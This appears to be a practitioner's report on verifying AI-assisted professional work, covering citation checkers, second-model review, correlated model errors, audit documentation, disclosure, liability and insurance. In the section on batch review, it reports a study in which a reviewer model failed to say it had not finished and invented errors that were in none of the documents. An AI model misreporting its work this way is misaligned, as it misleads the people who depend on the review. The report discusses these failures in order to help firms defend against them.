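Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five free tools on 104 references from three scholarly documents. They had checked the references by hand and found problems in 33, including wrong titles, authors and identifiers, as well as sources they could not verify. RefChecker flagged 32 of the 33 but also 36 of the 71 good references. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms (20) but missed 15 of the bad references.

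If the tools performed equally well on the bank's report, the average results would be:

| Tool | Invented references missed, out of 3 | Real references flagged, out of 197 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 0.1 | 100 |
| CheckIfExist | 0.2 | 94 |
| Hallucinator | 0.4 | 78 |
| HalRef | 0.8 | 147 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 1.4 | 55 |

With RefChecker, a person would still have to check about 103 references to find the three invented ones. The real number would probably be higher, because a report on bank branches cites company accounts, government statistics and press releases, few of which are in scholarly databases. The software is still worth running early, while the preparer can easily correct or replace a source. Someone still has to open the sources, because a match shows only that a publication exists.

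AI agents can also search for a cited source and read it. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to legal databases and the web, then tested it on legal briefs in which they had planted false citations. The agent caught all the nonexistent cases, 97.1% of the references that led to a different case, 84% of the misrepresented cases and 82.6% of the misquotations. It caught only 18.2% of the wrong page numbers, mainly because free databases often leave out the official pagination. It also found more than ten citation mistakes that lawyers had made before language models were in use. A similar agent could do the first search for a consulting firm if it had access to the sources, but many market studies are behind a paywall.

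The test in *Who Checks the Citations? (2026)* had a much higher share of false citations than a normal report would. Of its 4,499 citations, 1,107 contained a planted fault, while only three of the 200 in the bank's report are false. If an agent wrongly flagged just 5% of the bank's real references, it would raise about ten false alarms, compared with at most three true ones. A reviewer who had dismissed several false alarms in a row might then dismiss a true one as well.

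### A second model as reviewer

The FRC suggests having one model review another's work, since models differ in their abilities and biases. It adds that even the same model can give a meaningful review if the prompt sets different priorities.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared having the drafting model review its own work twice with replacing one of those reviews with one by another developer's model. The test used 30 pieces of computer code, tutorials and presentation scripts, apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by the drafting model, each in a new session, found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by an outside model found 56.7%. The mixed reviews were not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model tested, so the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer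 rather than from mixing models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap outside model, did no better than the drafting model reviewing its own work. The comparison also needs caution because Song could not fully verify the records of the same-model reviews.

The better pair still missed 65 of the 150 errors, which matters more to a firm about to release a report than the difference between the pairs. A firm can reasonably use an AI reviewer to find extra problems, but it should not approve a report just because the reviewer found none.

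An AI reviewer can miss most of the errors in a report if it receives too much text at once. *When Auditors Fabricate (2026)* tested Gemini 3.0 Pro on 60 documents with 180 planted errors. The model found 50% of the errors when it received one document at a time and 60% in small batches, a difference too small to mean much in that sample. In large batches it found 2.8%. It also did not report that it had failed to finish, and it listed errors that were in none of the documents, including a "telepathic squirrel". A firm should therefore give an AI reviewer one section at a time, ask it to quote the words it objects to, and search the report for those words before acting on the finding.

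Tests of an older model support the same conclusion. He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, planted errors in mostly Chinese financial documents. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, found 57% of the errors that required financial reasoning, compared with 44% for people. But only 28% of the model's reports of such errors were correct, compared with 85% of people's. Newer models should do better, but these results suggest that it is sensible to have AI search widely and a person decide which of its findings are real.

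AI reviewers are weakest at noticing omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence (2026)*, the best configurations detected between 24.6% and 36.9% of the facts that researchers had removed from clinical notes, and the higher rate came with more false alarms. In earlier research, doctors who reviewed notes without the source document found a similar share, a quarter to a third. Neither result is good enough for step 5, so a person should write the list of expected content and compare it with both the report and the source material.

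### How far models share errors

Asking several models from different companies to check a report gives a firm less assurance than it would if their mistakes were unrelated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models (2025)* found that models' errors overlap, and that the overlap is larger for more accurate models and for models from the same developer. Replacing two mediocre AI reviewers with two excellent ones would therefore reduce the number of errors but could make the remaining ones more alike.

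*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much AI models' errors overlap on a task similar to checking whether a source supports a claim. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine together provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of the "errors" concern sentences on which people also disagree.

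The overlap can be even greater on other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint (2026)* compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Unlike with citations, a surprising event can mislead all forecasters at once, so the bank's checker should not expect exactly this figure.

A majority vote among several models can be less accurate than one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law? (2026)* found that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. The best single model was right on 90.5%. A firm that consults several models should therefore send their disagreements to a person instead of letting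 the majority decide.

Disagreement does not expose every error, because sometimes all the models are wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models and found that 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%) were solved by none of them. No method of choosing among their answers could have got those problems right. Chen also shows that a firm cannot tell from the average correlation between pairs of models how often the whole group fails, so it has to measure group failures directly on work whose answers it knows.

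Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs drawn from 15 models, using readings of the models' internal activity as well as their written answers. Under one method of reading internal activity, the correlation between errors fell from 0.36 within a family to 0.26 across families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Under a second method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as how different the two were.

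Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that needs no answer key. The checker asks each model about a statement and its opposite in separate questions, such as "visits to the Leeds branch rose" and "visits to the Leeds branch did not rise". A model that accepts both has made a mistake, and a person needs to check the claim. The test misses the error when a model accepts the false statement and rejects the true one.

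### Repeated runs

Asking the same model several times can filter out some invented references. In *GhostCite*, the average consistency score across runs was up to 0.58 for real citations and up to 0.23 for invented ones. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* set a threshold of two matching runs out of three. For models without search, 88.9% of the references that met this threshold were real, compared with 28.6% of those that appeared in only one run.

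A filter that lets through one false reference in nine is useful for choosing which suggestions to pursue during drafting, but it isn't reliable enough for approving a report. Once a reference is in the draft, looking it up in a database takes less effort than three more runs and gives better evidence.

Repetition is even less reliable for judgements. A model that misreads an ambiguous contract may misread it the same way each time. Repeating a review can also add false alarms. Song describes an earlier experiment in which a second round of review by the same model produced 62% more of them and found no more of the real errors. If a firm repeats an AI review, it should start a new session and give the model a different task, such as checking only dates or only quotations.

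### The cost in reviewer hours

The bank's report might need about 30 hours of checking. The times below are assumptions, and a firm could replace them with its own.

| Work | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Record AI use and write the list of expected content | | 1.5 |
| Open every source and find the relevant passage | 200 sources, 5 minutes each | 16.7 |
| Read further in the sources behind the main findings | 60 sources, 5 more minutes each | 5 |
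| Recompute the figures | 80 figures, 3 minutes each | 4 |
| Compare the report with the list | | 2 |
| Check changes after the freeze | | 1 |
| Total | | 30.2 |

A report written without AI also needs a review, so only the extra hours count against the time saved:

net saving = drafting hours saved − extra checking hours − hours spent on corrections

Suppose that without AI, the team would have spent 80 hours drafting the report and a manager would have spent 12 hours reviewing it. With AI, drafting takes 45 hours and checking takes 30. The firm saves 35 hours of drafting but spends 18 more on checking, for a net saving of 17 hours before any time spent on corrections. If AI had saved only 18 hours of drafting, the extra checking would have offset the entire saving.

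The result also depends on who does the checking. If a manager costs twice as much per hour as the people who draft, the 18 extra hours cost as much as 36 drafting hours, and the firm loses money even though it saves time. To avoid this, the firm can ask a junior colleague who did not work on the draft to open the sources. The manager then rechecks a sample and spends the remaining time on the findings.

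Some of the time AI appears to save is only postponed reading. A consultant who writes without AI normally reads the sources while drafting. If the team skips that reading when it uses AI, someone has to do it during the check before release, usually closer to the deadline. It takes less work if the preparer opens each source when it first goes into the draft and copies out the relevant passage. If this cuts the later check from five minutes to two per reference, the reviewer saves ten hours on 200 references. The team can also consider whether the report needs all 200, since dropping 80 minor claims along with their references would save almost seven hours at five minutes each.

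Surveys of time saved may leave out the time other people spend checking the work. RICS cites a 2026 BCG survey in which a large percentage of regular AI users saved at least the equivalent of a working day each week. A user can save that time by passing the work to someone else. Accounting Today's *Errors in Deloitte report underscore need for care with AI* describes a poll of 1,150 American employees, 40% of whom had received polished but inadequate AI-generated work in the past month. To measure the real gain, a firm has to record both the preparer's and the reviewer's hours on each job.

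Checks can be worthwhile even when they cancel out the saving from using AI. At an assumed A$250 an hour, spending 12 hours opening the references in Deloitte's Australian report would have cost A$3,000, about 3% of the instalment the firm repaid. AI offers the most benefit on work that a person can confirm quickly, such as turning a checked table into a paragraph, and the least on reports with many citations.

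### A version for a small firm

A small firm can use the same six steps, because its documents are usually shorter. Suppose a two-partner accounting practice writes a 12-page memo with 15 references and 20 figures. At the same speeds, opening the sources takes 75 minutes and recomputing the figures takes an hour. The list of expected content takes another half hour and changes after the freeze take 15 minutes, so the whole check takes about three hours.

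Firms can keep the paperwork light. Pullinger and Rowlands let surveying firms assess whether AI suits each type of work in a standing written policy, which they review periodically, instead of repeating the assessment for every job. A small practice in another profession could do the same with one page listing its uses of AI and the checks each use requires. The preparer would then add a line or two to each memo about what AI did.

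A small practice may have nobody free to do a second review. If there are two partners, the other partner can take ten minutes to list what the memo should cover, working from the client's question without reading the draft. A sole practitioner can write the list before giving the AI its first prompt, then leave the finished memo until the next day. An AI reviewer can also search for errors, but its findings need checking against the text, just as they would in a large firm. Some firms also have access to trusted sources they may not be using. Hearn notes that staff at ICAEW member firms can use a library of accounting and tax material free of charge.

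If three hours is too much for the fee, the practice should use AI for less of the work. It could use AI only to revise wording, which a partner would compare with the original, and never to supply references, figures or quotations. The partner would still trace the claims, but would already have read most of the sources while writing the memo.

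## Records, disclosure and liability

A record of what AI did on a job helps the reviewer. It may matter more years later, when an inspector, a client's lawyer or an insurer asks how the firm reached its conclusion.

### What belongs on the engagement file

Auditors have the most detailed advice on keeping records of AI use. Under ISA 230, the standard on audit documentation, an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit must be able to understand from the file what the team did, what it found and how it reached its significant conclusions. The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) explains how to meet that test when a team uses AI. It is guidance, so the FRC assesses firms only against the standards.

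The FRC divides the record between the audit file and the firm's central records:

| Topic | On the audit file | Held centrally |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A short description of the tool and what the team used it for | The technology, the choice of model and how the firm developed the tool |
| Version | The version number, unless the software blocks all but the latest approved one | When the firm approved and retired each version |
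| Suitability | How this audit met the firm's conditions for using the tool | The conditions themselves |
| Inputs | The data or prompts entered, any changes to the settings, and how the team ensured the data was complete and accurate | Training and guidance on using the tool |
| Reliability | Approval for this audit, if the firm has not approved the tool for every audit | Tests and certification |
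| Outputs | How the team used them to reach a conclusion or plan more work | Guidance on interpreting them |

The more widely a firm uses a tool, the more of the record it can keep centrally. In the board-minutes example in the FRC's 2026 guidance, the auditor records only that they used an AI tool to focus their reading, and how its output affected their further work and conclusions.

A firm that buys a tool may be unable to get its full development history, but the firm should still record which versions the vendor supports and how the vendor will update them. If the vendor updates the tool continuously without version numbers, the firm should document how it makes sure the tool remains suitable.

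The FRC is less strict about tools that do not carry out audit procedures, such as a chatbot that answers questions about the firm's methods or a program that drafts working papers. The file may not have to mention them if an experienced auditor could understand the audit without knowing about them. Omitting the chatbot is reasonable, but omitting the drafting tool is risky because a manager who is unaware of it may not know to check the draft's sources. The FRC allows a team to add a note to help a reviewer, and this would usually be worthwhile for a drafting tool because it takes only a minute.

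### Reconstructing a conclusion

ISA 230 does not require a later reviewer to be able to rerun a procedure and get the same answer. This would often be impossible with a language model, because its answers vary and the vendor may have withdrawn it. Firms ordinarily keep audit files for at least five years, which is longer than many models stay available.

A prompt on its own is a poor record because it doesn't show the model's output. The FRC does not explicitly ask for a copy of the output, but a team that relied on it should save it, because the same prompt may not produce it again.

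A saved answer is evidence only of what the model wrote. Suppose the appliance maker's file contains an AI summary of a supplier contract, along with the prompt and the version number. A reviewer can see that the summary mentions no cap on liability but can't tell whether the contract had one. If the file also holds the contract and a note of which clauses the manager read, the reviewer can find out without relying on the model.

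The FRC's example of testing accounting entries at a retailer includes a good record of this kind. A machine-learning tool flags some entries because their values are unusual for their description and time of posting. The team finds that the values are correct. It then checks similar entries that the tool did not flag and finds that the transactions are genuine but someone gave them the wrong description. The team documents why it concluded that none of the entries was fraudulent and why it thinks the wrong descriptions are confined to that group. A later reviewer could follow this reasoning even if the tool no longer existed.

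When an audit team runs a tool more than once, the FRC leaves the team to judge whether to document each run or only the final one. Keeping only the last run is fine when the tool was polishing a paragraph. But if three runs produced warranty estimates of £6 million, £4.2 million and £4 million, a file containing only the last would omit a reason to doubt it. ISA 230 requires auditors to record how they dealt with information that conflicts with their conclusion on a significant matter, and the £6 million estimate could well count.

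An agent can generate thousands of lines of logs. If a firm keeps them all, it may be storing confidential client data, and the other side's lawyers may obtain the logs in a dispute. The FRC also warns that too much documentation takes time away from work that would improve the audit more. A sensible compromise is to keep full logs centrally for a fixed period and put on the file only the outputs that the team relied on, with evidence that someone checked them.

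### Whether to tell the client

The simplest rule is to disclose every use of AI, which lets the client decide what to accept and spares the firm from judging which uses matter. But so much ordinary software includes AI that almost every report would carry the same notice, and readers would learn little from it. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026), a paper on generative AI in Denmark and Romania, cites focus groups that wanted substantive uses disclosed in more detail than a bare label provides.

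The surveyors' standard and the Newfoundland engineers' guideline require disclosure only of material AI use, which produces fewer and more informative notices. But someone has to decide what is material before anyone knows about an error. Deloitte's Australian team thought of completing citations as a publishing task, and would probably have judged the use of AI for it immaterial.

A firm can also disclose its use of AI only when the client asks or the contract requires it, as the American engineers' ethics board concluded. The firm is responsible for the work whatever tools it used, and reports do not normally list tools such as spreadsheets. However, many clients do not know enough to ask.

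Disclosing AI use seems to reduce trust somewhat. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. Participants trusted people less when those people disclosed using AI. A favourable view of technology reduced the effect but did not remove it. The research paper, *The transparency dilemma*, reports that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, but fell further when a third party exposed the AI use. A firm that cares only about trust therefore gains from silence if discovery is unlikely, as it is with most confidential reports. That incentive is a reason to make disclosure a duty.

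The effect may vary by field. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* reports similar penalties in news but mixed results in advertising.

In *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies*, Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues (2025) had 92 managers in legal, audit and advisory roles at a consulting firm assess short research briefs for potential clients. Two junior analysts had written each brief without AI, then revised it with ChatGPT 3.5. Managers who were not told which briefs had been revised with AI could not tell the difference. Among them, 78% thought AI had contributed to the revised briefs, and 73% thought the same of the originals. They also rated the revised briefs about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale.

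Managers who knew about the AI estimated that the revised briefs had taken about a quarter fewer hours than the originals, although the revisions had actually taken longer. This gives junior staff a reason to hide AI use from their managers. Hiding it from managers harms quality control more than hiding it from clients, because it weakens the firm's own review. Disclosure also had a benefit. Among managers who had not been told about the AI, those who worried about its risks were less willing to let analysts use it, but Yang and colleagues found no such link among managers who had been told.

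The managers were judging colleagues' work rather than buying it, so the results may not apply to clients. Telling clients when AI use is material seems the most workable rule, provided that the firm decides in advance which tasks count as material. Using AI to supply references, figures, quotations or legal analysis should always count, however small the task seems.

### Who answers for an AI error

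The client normally has a contract with the firm, not with the partner or the software company. Negligence law and professional discipline can also apply to parties outside that contract.

| | Contract | Negligence | Professional discipline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | Owes the client the agreed service, often with a cap on liability | Generally liable for careless work by its staff, including careless use of AI | Regulators can sanction the firms they register |
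| Engagement partner | Usually not a party | Sometimes personally liable, depending on the country and the firm's legal form | Answers for direction, supervision and review |
| Licensed engineer | Usually not a party unless self-employed | Can be personally liable for their own negligence in many places | Can lose the licence |
| AI vendor | Answers to the firm under terms that usually limit liability | Largely untested | Outside the professions' disciplinary systems |

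A client that sues for negligence generally has to show that the firm owed it a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably competent professional and caused a loss. If the warranty memo cites an invented study but £4 million is the right amount, the auditor was careless but probably caused the client no loss. A disciplinary body can still act against the auditor, because it does not have to prove a loss.

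In England, *Caparo v Dickman* (1990) established that a company's auditors generally owe no duty to individual investors who rely on its published accounts. If the right amount was £6 million and a bank lent money on the strength of the accounts, the bank would usually need to show that the auditor had accepted responsibility to it specifically to claim successfully against the auditor.

In *AI*, a law firm's article on the future of audit, Jones and Highley (2026) expect courts to apply ordinary negligence principles to AI-assisted audits. They doubt that an AI system's mistake would by itself give the firm a defence or lower the standard of care. In an investigation, they expect the FRC to want records of why the firm chose the tool, how the firm tested it, how much the team used it, how people reviewed the output and why they considered it reliable.

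The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five lawyers who signed AI-assisted filings containing fabricated legal authorities had broken the rule on verifying what they file, although it released one from further sanctions. That rule does not apply to audit reports or engineering drawings, but a partner who signs one would have similar trouble arguing in defence that a colleague had used the AI.

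The firm may try to recover its loss from the vendor. Jones and Highley think liability is unlikely to shift to the vendor, because vendors will exclude it in their standard terms, though no court has yet ruled on this. If a vendor capped its liability at a year's subscription of £20,000 and the client claimed £2 million, the firm could recover at most 1%. Responsibility is also hard to divide when a vendor builds the model, the firm configures it and an auditor writes the prompt. Jones reports in *The risks and rewards of AI* that audit firms need more clarity on where each party's responsibility ends.

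### Careless use and failure to use

For now, a negligence claim is much more likely to concern careless use of AI than failure to use it. For instance, an auditor might accept an output without checking it or ignore an unusual transaction that a tool had flagged.

The opposite complaint, that an auditor failed to use a tool, is easiest to imagine at a firm that requires one. In the FRC's retailer example, the firm requires auditors to use its tool for unusual entries on every audit where the data is good enough and other work has not already dealt with the fraud risk. If an auditor skipped the tool without a reason and missed a fraud it would have flagged, the client's lawyer could cite the firm's own rule.

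A firm that has no such tool is in a stronger position. Courts usually compare a professional with competent others in the profession, and Jones and Highley describe a market in which the six largest audit firms have invested heavily in AI while many others are waiting. But common practice is not always a defence. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, tugboats lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings because they had no working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held these owners liable.

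In The T.J. Hooper, a US appeals court held tug owners liable for not equipping their tugs with working radios, which were cheap and obviously useful. The benefit of AI audit tools is harder to show. Firms seldom publish how often these tools miss what they are meant to find, so a client would struggle to prove that a reasonable auditor would have used one. Good comparisons with manual work would make that argument easier.

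### Outcomes so far

The known consequences of AI errors in client work have mostly been commercial, such as Deloitte's partial refund in Australia. Few if any public disciplinary decisions concern an accountant's, consultant's or engineer's use of AI in a deliverable.

Errors are probably much more common than penalties. Randall (2026), in *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, reports that more than six in ten financial services professionals surveyed believe their firm has done this. The headline overstates the finding, because those beliefs may be wrong and several respondents may work for the same firm.

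Penalties may also come later. DataSnipper, which sells audit software, wrote after a talk by an FRC speaker that inspections have not caught up with AI use on audit files, largely because of a one-year lag. Clients' claims can take even longer.

Firms have also disciplined staff for using AI to cheat in internal training exams. Those cases raise questions about honesty and about what the staff learned, but they don't show how well a firm checks its client work, because no client received the exam answers.

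### Expert reports in court

Courts have dealt with AI errors more openly. Accountants, valuers and engineers often write expert reports for lawsuits, and the opposing side has good reason to check their sources. Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) covers four American rulings. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Expert Report Admitted Despite AI Hallucinations in Citations* (2025) and NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026) each describe one ruling.

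| Case | How AI was involved | What happened to the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *Weber* (2024) | The expert used a chatbot to double-check a valuation | Rejected, partly for other reasons |
| *Kohls v. Ellison* (January 2025) | A model helped draft a declaration that cited two nonexistent articles | Excluded |
| *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight* (April 2025) | The expert wrote the report, then used AI to confirm the findings | Allowed |
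| *Concord v. Anthropic* (May 2025) | A model formatted a citation and changed it into a nonexistent article | One paragraph struck out |
| Valsartan litigation (September 2025) | An AI search tool led to about ten false citations | Not excluded |
| *LeDouxx v. Outliers* (August 2026) | AI tools invented citations to academic articles | Excluded, and the claim dismissed |

*Concord* closely resembles the Deloitte case because the error arose when someone asked a model to format a citation to a real article. The lawyers' manual check missed the error, and the judge thought it damaged the credibility of the whole declaration.

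Poor records counted against the expert in *Weber*, who could not recall the prompts or explain the chatbot's sources when testifying. The expert in *Ferlito* had reached an independent conclusion before using AI, so the opinion did not depend on the chatbot's answers.

The rulings on invented sources are harder to reconcile. In the Valsartan case, about contaminated medicines, the claimants argued that the false citations mostly concerned background facts. The defendants replied that the expert had copied wording from the fake sources and had at first testified to reading some of them. The court-appointed special master still found the expert's method reliable, and suggested that the expert could face cross-examination and the claimants might pay some costs. The judge in *Kohls*, however, considered the expert's credibility too badly damaged. An expert therefore cannot safely assume that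 a court will excuse a false citation because it concerns only background facts.

These rulings decide whether a court will consider the evidence, not whether the expert owes the client compensation. But in *LeDouxx*, losing the expert meant losing the case, and a client might try to recover that kind of loss. Blame could be hard to divide there, because the client's lawyer admitted helping to prepare the expert reports and using the AI tools.

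Firms that write expert reports should expect more questions from the lawyers who hire them. *Egregious Errors in Expert Evidence* argues that American lawyers' duty to verify what they file probably extends to their experts' work. In Britain, the Expert Witness Institute's *Why you must verify AI generated content in your expert report* advises lawyers to ask experts whether and how they intend to use AI.

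### Professional indemnity insurance

Professional indemnity insurance, usually called errors and omissions cover in the United States, pays for claims that a firm's work was negligent. In the past, most policies didn't mention AI, so they could cover an AI error like any other mistake. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* reports that insurers are moving away from such policies. Some insurers now cover AI explicitly, while others exclude it or narrow the cover by changing definitions, which a firm may notice only when it makes a claim.

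Insurers have not settled on how to treat AI. In September 2026, *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026) found no clear standard. By November, AI exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are writing AI cover into their policies, while American insurers concentrate on exclusions.

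Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports 2,369 generative AI exclusion records in force, but this is not a count of professional firms that have lost cover. A widely discussed standard exclusion, introduced in January 2026, applies to general liability policies and concerns injury, property damage and advertising claims. A wrong consulting report normally causes only financial loss, which is a matter for the firm's professional liability policy.

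Insurers are also asking firms more about AI when policies come up for renewal. The owner of a law firm told the Law Society Gazette that the number of AI questions on the renewal form was hard to believe. Browne Jacobson's *Questions professional indemnity insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage* suggests asking where a firm uses AI, whether a person always reviews important work, and what liability terms are in its contracts with AI vendors. Accountants might have to explain how they verify AI-generated tax returns, and construction professionals how they check AI designs against building codes.

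According to Browne Jacobson, professional indemnity policies commonly exclude claims where the firm has signed away rights to recover the money from someone else. Most AI vendors limit their liability, so a firm could weaken its own cover by accepting a vendor's standard terms. The firm may need the insurer to amend the policy.

An AI exclusion in an insurance policy is most dangerous for a firm that cannot say where it used AI. Suppose the bank closes twelve branches and sues because the real saving is far below the £3.6 million a year in the report. An analyst had left the lease costs out of a spreadsheet, and AI had only tidied the text. If the policy excludes claims "arising out of" AI, the insurer might argue that the whole report arose out of AI. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over coverage under the new exclusions. The insurer usually has to prove that an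 exclusion applies, but it could use emails and software logs as evidence, and the firm would find these hard to rebut without a record of which parts came from AI.

A good record can also count against the firm, because if it shows that AI produced the wrong saving, the insurer can use it as proof that the exclusion applies. A firm therefore needs to read the exclusion before relying on AI for work that could cause a large loss. It also needs to know how its staff use AI before it fills in the renewal form. In Britain, an insurer may be able to reduce a payment if the firm failed to disclose AI use that a reasonable search would have revealed, and may refuse all claims if the failure was deliberate or reckless.

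Firms also need records for work they have already finished. Professional indemnity policies usually cover claims made during the policy year, whenever the firm did the work. An AI exclusion added at a 2027 renewal could therefore apply to a report issued in 2025, when the firm may have kept no record of AI use.
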